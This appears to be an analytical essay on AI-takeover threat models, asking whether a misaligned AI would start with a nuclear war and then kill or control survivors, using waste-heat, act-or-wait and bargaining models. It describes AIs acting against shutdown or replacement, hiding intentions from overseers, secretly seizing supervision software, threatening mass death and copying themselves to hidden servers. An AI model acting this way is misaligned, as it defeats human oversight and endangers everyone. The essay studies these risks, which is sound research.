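After a preparatory war, an AI might want safety, so that no group of people could destroy it or its industry. It might want permanent control, so that people could never again decide the world's future. Or it might want everyone dead. RAND counted only total extinction as success, but an AI that wanted safety or control could achieve its goal without killing every survivor.

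| Goal | What the AI must bring about | How long it must last | If 5,000 farmers survive unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nobody can do serious damage to its bases | Until its industry is too large to destroy | Success |
| Permanent control | Nobody can regain power | For as long as people exist | Success, unless their descendants rebuild |
| Extinction | Nobody is alive | It only has to happen once | Failure |

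The AI's safety depends on how dangerous the strongest surviving group is. A submarine crew that knew where the factories were could be a greater threat than 800 million hungry farmers. Human extinction would require even the best-hidden group to die, however weak it was.

An AI that dominated the world for a century and then lost to the survivors' great-grandchildren would not have achieved permanent control.

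### Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The Observatory concludes that an AI could take control in a similar way and cause extinction afterwards "by any means and over any timespan".

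The German occupation of the Netherlands partly supports this. The occupiers and their collaborators used population registers to find Jews, and murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 who lived there. Control of the country made killing on that scale much easier, but thousands still survived in hiding, even in a small, flat country with good records.

The Dutch surrender is a poor model for what would follow a nuclear war. A German army was already deep inside the country, and the Dutch commander surrendered partly because the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht. His soldiers were still organised enough to obey him, and most Dutch people still had homes and families to protect. A nuclear war might kill everyone with the authority to surrender, and people who had already lost their cities would have less to fear from a threat.

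The survivors might not know that there was an AI to surrender to. If they believed that Russia or the United States had attacked them, the AI would have to reveal itself before it could demand anything, which might unite former enemies against it. It could instead pose as a human government and hand out food in return for obedience. If the AI wanted only safety, the survivors' ignorance might protect it as well as a surrender would, because they would not look for the factories of an enemy they did not know about.

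Dutch resistance also continued abroad. The government escaped to London, and the country regained its freedom five years later because other states had kept fighting. An AI that forced one country to surrender would likewise risk losing control of it until it had dealt with the other countries.

### Extinction as a side effect

If an AI in control had no deadline, as the Observatory claims, it could also cause extinction without ever setting out to kill the survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they did not start to rebuild, but argues that the AI's growing industry would eventually make the Earth unliveable for them.

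*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an "unintentional omnicide" in which nobody has the goal of killing humanity, though robots do kill people who protest violently. Robots take over nearly all work and much of politics. In more and more regions, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming. After a nuclear war, an AI would not have to outbid farmers for their land.

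Heat sets a limit that is easier to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much this would warm a planet. If T0 is the present average temperature in kelvins, Q the waste heat per square metre, S the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere and A the share of it that the planet reflects, the warming ΔT is given by

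ΔT/T0 = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Waste heat today averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has almost no effect on the Earth's temperature. Warming the planet by 12 °C would take about 42 watts per square metre, roughly 1,000 times as much, assuming a starting temperature of 288 K, a solar constant of 1,360 watts per square metre and an albedo of 0.3. Warming of that size could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for most mammals, including humans. People might survive near the poles for a while, but two more doublings of energy use would bring the warming to about 42 °C, and the planet could then start to lose its water.

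A thousandfold increase is ten doublings. At 1 per cent growth a year, this would take about 700 years. At the yearly doubling that Binder estimated for an intact automated economy, it would take ten. Suppose instead that an AI came out of a war with 20 megawatts, about a millionth of the world's present energy use. It would need 30 doublings to cause 12 °C of warming:

| Time for the AI's energy use to double | Time until 12 °C of warming |
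|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 years |
| 2.3 years | 69 years |
| 6.9 years | About 200 years |

These dates rest on the strong assumption that growth stays steady across a billionfold increase. Balbi and Lingam's model is also deliberately simple. Solar power would add less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, although the panels would compete with crops for land. The AI might move its industry into space, or have goals that gave it no reason to keep growing.

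If the growth did happen, it would solve the problem that makes bombs, disease and drones fail. The AI would not have to find anyone, because the heat would reach a hidden valley in Siberia as well as Australia. Separate refuges would no longer give people many independent chances of survival.

### Reasons to leave people alive

An AI with that much industry would also lose very little by sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. It would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough to save them, though perhaps only in a shelter while the oceans boiled.

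Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on how likely an AI is to care about people at all. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive, while one of his readers put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

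Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to have such concern for humans. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, they point out that you could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you probably don't. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, an amount Arnault could easily afford to send you but won't.

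Whether an AI would kill every survivor depends largely on the form its goals take. If it cared only about how things were finally arranged, it would have no particular reason to leave any matter in the form of people. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, an online discussion, includes the reply that human motives often don't work like that. Even fairly utilitarian people would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar reluctance, but nobody yet knows how likely this is.

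Slight concern also may not protect people in a war-first scenario. Greenblatt thinks it would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, and that weaker AIs are more likely to kill large numbers of people because people are a greater threat to them. An AI that needed a nuclear war to win would not be overwhelmingly strong, and it would already have shown that it was willing to cause hundreds of millions of deaths. Greenblatt's average for all takeovers may therefore be too optimistic for those that begin with a nuclear war.

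Competition could have the same effect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals gains little by growing a few days faster, but that lead could decide a war between two AIs, so each might take whatever people needed to live. This pressure would disappear if the preparatory war had destroyed every rival, but if one remained in China or Finland, an arms race between the AIs would threaten the survivors.

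An AI that could not yet run power stations or make chips would have good reason to keep alive the people who could, as Heninger argued for AI Impacts. Soares compares people in this position to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Once robots could do the work, the AI would need another reason to spare these workers. In Clymer's story, that reason is a trace of the AI's early ethical training.

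The survivors could also try to bargain. Before a war, governments could offer an AI factories, electricity and legal rights, and could threaten to bomb it if it refused. After a war, most survivors would have little to offer except labour, and would have no way to enforce a promise. If Australia survived, it would be in a stronger position, because the AI might prefer a truce to fighting the Australian air force.

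### How long survivors would need to become a threat

Soares also argues that an AI would have reason to kill everyone because people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that had just come through a nuclear war might have only a few factories, so it would not yet have that advantage, and its safety would depend on whether it could rebuild before the survivors did.

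*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) gives a rough estimate based on history. Societies took about 500 years to get from a pre-industrial economy to a modern one. If survivors had to start again from hunting and gathering, Jehn expects recovery to take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. China moved most of its farm workers into other jobs in only 50 years, but it was able to copy countries that had already industrialised.

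Survivors would still have books, tools and scrap metal to help them rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, took this into account in a draft from 2019 and 2020. She estimated that even if people had lost farming and industry altogether, recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. She later warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong.

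The population would recover sooner than industry. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez notes that a population growing at about 2.2 per cent a year, the fastest rate the world has ever had, increases roughly tenfold in a century. At that rate, 800 million survivors could become eight billion again in little more than 100 years.

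An AI would therefore have little reason to hurry to kill survivors in farming villages, provided its own industry was growing. If it went from 1,000 robots to a million in 23 years, it would reach a million long before the villages had steelworks. But if its machines wore out slightly faster than it could replace them, with a growth rate of 0.15 a year and a wear rate of 0.2, only about seven of the 1,000 robots would be left after a century, and the survivors could win by outlasting it.

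The survivors who were hardest to find would also be the least dangerous. A family hidden in a forest could not bomb a factory. To become a threat, its descendants would need mines, refineries and airfields, which would be much easier for machines to spot than a hidden family. An AI that wanted safety could watch for new industry and destroy it without hunting down every survivor. The main exception would be a rival AI running on salvaged chips, which might need only one building and a field of solar panels.

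A surviving state would be a much more urgent danger, because it might already have aircraft, engineers and a data centre with a copy of a capable AI, and could use them to threaten the first AI within months. Rodriguez thinks society might carry on in some continents even if it collapsed in others. For an AI that wanted only safety, a preparatory war would be enough by itself if it left no state with these resources and gave the AI time to build an industry too large to destroy. A war between the United States and Russia would fall short of this if it spared India, Brazil and Australia.

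Permanent control would require more than a war. According to 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, Rodriguez put the chance of eventual recovery at 90 to 97 per cent even if a nuclear war and the winter after it killed between 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She was not assuming a hostile AI. Such an AI would have to prevent a recovery that would otherwise probably happen. People can also prepare to recover faster. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) cites stored technical knowledge and the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples. The AI would have to watch the survivors for generations, or grow so strong that their recovery no longer mattered, but it would not have to kill those who stayed poor and scattered.

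The war alone would not cause extinction, and natural disasters would be unlikely to kill the survivors soon. Rodriguez's draft puts the natural risk of human extinction at about 1 in 870,000 a year. Small, damaged groups would be at greater risk, but an AI that wanted everyone dead would still have to hunt them down or expand its industry until they had nowhere left to live.

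## Whether war first is a coherent plan

An AI that needed to start its takeover with a nuclear war would probably be unable to kill the survivors without human industry, because an AI capable of that would hardly need the war.

### The dilemma

An AI with enough machines, factories and power stations to hunt down scattered survivors for decades would already be as strong as a large country. It could defend its bases, or have so many that no air force could destroy them all. A nuclear war would mostly destroy things it could otherwise have taken over intact.

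But an AI could be on track to eventually kill the survivors and still be unable to withstand a missile attack now. Suppose it had one remote factory that would keep growing as long as nobody bombed it. The AI could not kill the survivors of a war this year, but perhaps it could in 30 years. A war might make sense for such an AI because it would weaken the only enemies able to stop the factory from growing. Shulman's industrial seed fits this description.

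An AI that still depended on human workers would be much worse off, because it would grow weaker every year while the survivors recovered.

War first is therefore a coherent plan only for an AI that could rebuild from whatever the war leaves but is too small to withstand an attack by states at full strength. An AI might not stay in that position for long. Suppose its industry could sustain itself with 1,000 robots and would be too large to destroy once it had a million. Growing from one to the other takes about ten doublings. If the robots doubled every year, roughly the rate that Binder estimated for an intact automated economy, the AI would be vulnerable for about ten years.

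A nuclear war would weaken the AI's enemies but also slow its growth. If its industry took 2.3 years to double after the war, the AI would be vulnerable for 23 years instead of ten. Suppose that without a war there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody finds and destroys this industry. The AI's chance of surviving ten years is then 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. For it to have the same chance of surviving 23 years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 9 per cent. The war would therefore have to more than halve the yearly risk to improve the AI's chance of survival, even if the war itself could not destroy the industry.

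### The size problem

The war would have to be large enough to break the states that could stop the AI, but small enough to spare what the AI needed. These requirements conflict because states and AIs depend on many of the same things. Arms factories and data centres draw power from the same grid, and both need chips, ports and engineers. A war that deprived governments of these would deprive the AI of them too, unless it had its own.

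A particular problem is that the war could destroy the computers the AI runs on. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China might attack American AI projects to avoid falling hopelessly behind. He notes that the computing power is very centralised and fairly easy to destroy, and thinks a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough of the grid and enough data centres to set AI development back by years. That may be too pessimistic about the grid, given EPRI's findings, but an AI running in those data centres would face the same danger as its rivals.

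A counterforce war would come closest to the right size, because it would spare most industry. But governments would already be mobilised and could use that industry to rearm. They might be short of missiles for a few years, but the AI would need the shortage to last 23 years.

A suitable war exists only if the smallest war that would break the resistance is smaller than the largest one the AI could survive in working order. Since the AI could not control the war, it would want a wide gap between the two. It could prepare to survive a larger war by storing fuel and putting factories in remote places. But well-hidden factories are also harder for an intact air force to find, so the same preparations would reduce the size of the war it needed. If that size fell to zero, the AI would not need a war.

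### Waiting while people build the machines

An AI that could hide its intentions might get people to build the industry it needs. In his interview with Patel, Shulman describes a violent early takeover as only one of two scenarios. In the other, AIs secretly gain control of the software meant to supervise them, and then wait. Companies and governments keep building chip factories, computers and robots, and receive reports that all is well. Eventually, a largely automated army disobeys an order.

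Shulman thinks distrust between states could lead people to build such an army. A country that was a year or two ahead in AI could safely put off the most dangerous kinds of automation. If its rivals were close behind, it might automate anyway for fear of being helpless against them. An AI waiting for the army to be built would benefit from tension between the great powers, as the AIs do in AI 2027, but a nuclear war would interrupt the construction.

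Waiting would also protect the AI while it was weak. Giant data centres are limited in number, and governments can identify them. An AI that revealed itself early would risk losing them, whereas one that seemed to be working well would get more.

Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside superintelligence and supposes that each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Such AIs could still defeat humanity, he argues, because there would be so many of them. He assumes that training the first one takes 10^30 computer operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run

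10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of AI work. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year. It is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and their reserves, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

These AIs mostly behave themselves while people multiply them and give them more of the economy to run. Karnofsky compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. People could attack the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies could buy it for them, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. It might later become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

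A nuclear war would be a poor choice for AIs whose main strength was their number. If it disabled 99 per cent of the world's computing power, 300 million copies would be reduced to three million. The AIs would also lose the economy that paid for new ones. A headquarters with its own power supply might survive, but it would lose nearly all the help Karnofsky expects from AIs elsewhere.

### Threats and deals

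An AI might also gain more from threatening mass destruction than from causing it. Shulman describes an AI with a biological weapon that could kill most of humanity. The AI would have something like a nuclear superpower's deterrent, but wouldn't need the mines and heavy equipment that nuclear weapons require. Governments that had planned to destroy its data centres would have to decide whether they were willing to lose most of their citizens. The AI could demand only that they leave it alone while it built robots.

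Patel objected that governments should prefer even terrible losses to a permanent loss of power, since the AI would obviously be preparing a takeover. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true. He doesn't think the threat would be enough for a takeover by itself, but it could prevent many of the countermeasures that a preparatory war is supposed to prevent. It would also leave the factories and power stations standing.

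The threat would reveal that the AI was hostile while every army was still intact, and governments might doubt that the AI would kill the human workers it depended on. A preparatory war would let the AI stay hidden, as long as nobody worked out how the fighting had started.

The AI could also offer rewards. Shulman suggested it might approach countries that were behind in AI and offer advanced technology in return for land, workers and data centres. Patel hoped no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would worry about another accepting first, and that an AI that improved its allies' weapons would need fewer allies. Human factions pursuing their own interests might then do much of the work of subduing humanity. A large nuclear war would kill many of these possible partners and ruin what they had to offer.

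Some misaligned AIs might prefer a deal with their own developers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that have at most a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such an AI would expect a more capable model to replace it soon. Its developers could offer to put money into a foundation that served its interests if it admitted its misalignment and helped make later models safe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a similar argument that a somewhat stronger AI, able to attempt a takeover but unsure of success, might cooperate if given the option.

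The AI would need a reason to believe the offer. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle, because AIs are not legal persons and cannot sue a company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also calls making credible promises a key difficulty, but describes the problem as more manageable than earlier work did. A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on when a misaligned AI would act, points out that people with unusual goals rarely try to conquer the world. They trade, campaign or seek legal rights instead, and an AI no stronger than the rest of the world combined might do the same.

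### Reasons to act early

All these alternatives take time, and an AI might not have enough. Shulman says some AIs would want to move before the robots were ready, both because later AIs might replace them and because people might discover them during the delay. He thinks the risk of discovery is considerable. An AI would face conditions that no human conspiracy has: developers can test it again and again, and training pushes it to do well whenever they check its work, even if the task is to design defences against a robot rebellion.

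Replacement would matter to an AI mainly if the next model had different goals. *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that further training could change an AI's goals by accident. Its developers might also abandon it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a better model or a dispute on the company's board. The AI would have to weigh how fast its goals were likely to change against how fast its chances of success were improving. If it expected its successor to want roughly the same things, it could leave the takeover to the successor. Redwood Research thinks an early AI would have difficulty ensuring that its successor shared its goals, because its developers had already failed to give the AI itself the goals they intended.

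The AI would have a more specific reason for war if a rival was about to overtake it. If a competing project was six months from a decisive lead, the AI might accept heavy damage to its own computers to destroy the competitor's. This would make sense only if the AI expected to recover first, which it might if it had a remote factory and no rival had anything similar. If both depended on the grid, neither would be ahead for long after a war, and a third project in a country outside the war could overtake them.

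States might also attack the AI's data centres without knowing that it was misaligned. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack or sabotage American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The American response matters less to an AI in one of those data centres, which would face about a 42 per cent chance of such an attack however the United States responded. Most of the attacks he lists are not nuclear, and he expects sabotage and cyberattacks to come first.

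An AI might also be indifferent to its own survival, as Heninger conceded in his argument for AI Impacts. Such an AI would not need to worry about the size of the war, but its indifference explains only why it might start one. If it had made no provision for its own survival, it could not kill the survivors later. The two-stage plan requires an AI that cares whether at least one copy of it remains to carry out the second stage, even if it is indifferent to losing the others.

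### A model of acting now or waiting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that wanted to keep running would turn against the people who could shut it down. The AI receives one unit of reward in each period. It values a reward one period later at a fraction γ of a reward now, and people shut it down with probability p in each period. If it cooperates for ever, its expected reward is

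1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control at once, it loses the first period's reward and pays a cost C, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. Its reward is then

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a risk p of 0.01 per period, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. The AI should therefore attack if it would lose less than about 49 units. This means a patient AI would accept very large losses to remove a small risk.

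That result depends on Saklakov's assumption that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability s, and that the AI gets nothing if it fails. Even if confrontation had no other downside, the AI would prefer it only if s were above 0.51. If s were 0.075, the risk of a shutdown would have to be about 13 per cent in each period, instead of 1 per cent, for the AI to prefer confrontation. Saklakov also assumes that the AI's prospects never improve, so it should attack immediately or not at all. He acknowledges in a footnote that the choice would be more complicated for an AI that was becoming more capable.

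A simple model with invented numbers can include that improvement. Suppose an AI starts a nuclear war now. There is a 30 per cent chance that the war is of a suitable size and hits the right countries. If it is, there is a 50 per cent chance that enough of the AI's hardware survives, and then a 50 per cent chance that it completes the second stage. Its overall chance of success is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

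Now suppose it waits three years while people build robots. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody discovers, replaces or overtakes it. If it gets through all three years, it succeeds with probability 0.6. Its chance is

0.8³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.31

Waiting is about four times as good as starting the war now. If r is the yearly risk that the AI loses its opportunity, the two choices are equally good when (1 − r)³ × 0.6 = 0.075, which gives r = 0.5. War now is the better choice only if the AI expects a yearly risk above 50%.

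The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The break-even risk is the yearly risk above which acting now is better.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait three years at 20% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.5% | 31% | 50% |
| Hurried war: hardware survives 0.2, second stage 0.2 | 1.2% | 31% | 73% |
| Well-prepared war: suitable war 0.5, hardware 0.8, second stage 0.8 | 32% | 31% | 19% |
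| Waiting leads to success with only 0.2 | 7.5% | 10% | 28% |

At a yearly risk of 20 per cent, an AI that had to wait more than about nine years would do better to act now, even with only a 7.5 per cent chance of success. Early war is therefore most attractive to an AI that expects robots to improve slowly. But slow progress in robotics would also make it harder for the AI to rebuild after the war and hunt the survivors.

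The hurried war is probably a better guide than the well-prepared one to what an AI under pressure could do, because an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have had little time to build a hidden factory. The conditions that make waiting dangerous therefore also tend to make the war less likely to succeed. The AI in the third row has already prepared thoroughly, perhaps over several years in which nobody caught it, so it would have some reason to think that nobody would catch it in the next three years either.

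The model also leaves out other ways of acting early, and urgency favours nuclear war only if war is better than all of them. An AI that could not wait might make a threat, offer a deal or copy itself to hidden servers. If hiding gave it a 10 per cent chance of eventual success, that would beat the 7.5 per cent chance from war. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount should also prefer any reliable offer worth more than 7.5 per cent of what it would gain by winning.

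### How shifts in power could still lead to war

Humans and AIs might fight even if both would prefer a settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies James Fearon's bargaining theory to this case. He describes war as a lottery over a pot of resources. If a side wins with probability p and the war destroys a share d of the pot, war is worth p(1 − d) of the original pot to that side.

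If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave each of them more than 0.4. A nuclear war might destroy four-fifths, in which case each side would expect only 0.1 and even a very unequal deal would be better for both.

An AI with a hidden factory might lose much less in a war than people would. Suppose the winner would take everything, but the war would destroy a tenth of its value to the AI and four-fifths of its value to people. If each side were equally likely to win, war would be worth 0.45 of the total to the AI and 0.1 to people. They could still agree on any division that gave the AI between 0.45 and 0.9. Being better able to survive a nuclear war would let the AI demand more, but would not by itself make war its best choice.

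One cause of war in Goldstein's account is disagreement about who would win. People find it hard to measure what AIs can do, and they have no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. He also expects many people to overrate their own chances because they think of AI as a docile tool. Suppose people give themselves a 90 per cent chance of winning and the AI gives itself 70 per cent. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, they expect to get 0.72 and 0.56 of the original total by fighting. These add up to more than the whole, so no deal can satisfy both. But if war would destroy at least half of the total for each side, even two sides certain of victory would expect no more than 0.5 each, and a deal could still satisfy both. Overconfidence alone therefore poorly explains a nuclear war that both sides knew would be ruinous.

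A shift in power can do more damage, because it can rule out every peaceful deal. Suppose there is one pot now and another later, and whoever wins a war fought now gets both. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance later, because the AI is improving. War destroys a fifth of each pot. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to people. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first pot, worth 1. Later it can leave them with only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is what they could expect from fighting then. Their total would be 1.16, so they would do better to attack even if the AI offered them everything it had now. Promising them more later would not help, because the AI could not commit to keeping the promise.

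If war would destroy four-fifths of everything, people in this example would keep the peace. But if more than seven pots were still to come after the shift, they would do better to attack now, because a fifth of a long future that they would probably control is worth more than the small share the AI would leave them. A shift in power could therefore justify even a nuclear war, provided people believed the shift was large and permanent.

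Goldstein expects such shifts because more data and computing power make AIs more capable, sometimes suddenly, and because AIs may improve one another. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth, which gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain. Some disputes would be almost impossible to settle. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and so less able to resist people's next demand.

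In the example, the side that is losing power attacks. The AI's position is improving, so it would rather wait, which agrees with the act-or-wait model. It would have a reason to strike first only if it expected people to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side may want to strike first although both would prefer to cooperate. They also argue that governments may not attack early, because many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An AI that understood this would estimate its yearly risk as lower.

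A war between people and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so there would be no obvious limit that both sides could respect. Data centres may also be inside human cities. An AI that was counting on a limited war would therefore face a worse size problem if people discovered during the war that it was their enemy.

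Goldstein's theory fits open conflict better than a preparatory war. An AI that secretly sets two states against each other makes no offers, because it is hiding its part in the conflict. Shifts in power could explain why the AI felt it had to act and, separately, why the states were ready to fight, but not why the AI would choose this war over a threat or a deal.

### An AI that misjudges its own readiness

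An AI might try war first even if it is a bad plan. The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the first AI to attack will probably be one that has badly overestimated its chances. In a supporting simulation of 1,000 hostile AIs, each needs ten years of preparation to be reasonably sure of winning. The AIs' estimates of that time are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years, and each AI attacks when its estimated time is up.

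In one run, the first attack came after about three years. Most runs gave a similar result, because the lowest of 1,000 such estimates usually lies a little more than three standard deviations below the average. With only ten AIs, the first attack most often came after about seven and a half years, which was still too early. With three AIs, the first attacker had a fair chance of being ready.

Most of the 1,000 AIs in the simulation would have won if they had been left to finish preparing. The first attack could spoil their plans by alerting people, or make them attack early too, before governments tightened security. This effect depends on the AIs making independent errors, but a thousand copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, so they might behave more like a single AI. It also depends on how AIs decide when to attack. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one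 reader expects some early AIs to attack too soon whether or not it is rational. Another replies that an AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of taking over would probably be quite rational.

An AI planning for a nuclear war would find its own readiness especially hard to judge. It could practise running a chip factory, but not with the grid down and half its suppliers destroyed. It would have to guess how governments would behave, which targets they would choose and how long its machines would last. In the act-or-wait model, an AI that overestimated each of its three chances by half would expect to succeed about 25 per cent of the time instead of 7.5. It would then prefer war to waiting once the yearly risk passed about 25 per cent, although the correct threshold was 50.

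Overconfidence could also prevent the war. An AI that misjudged governments might produce a clumsy forgery that officials saw through, exposing the AI before anyone launched a missile. But starting a war might be easier for the AI than surviving it. If it overestimated only its ability to rebuild, it could cause hundreds of millions of deaths and then shut down when its fuel ran out. The survivors would then face a second stage only if another AI had working machines and a reason to use them against people.
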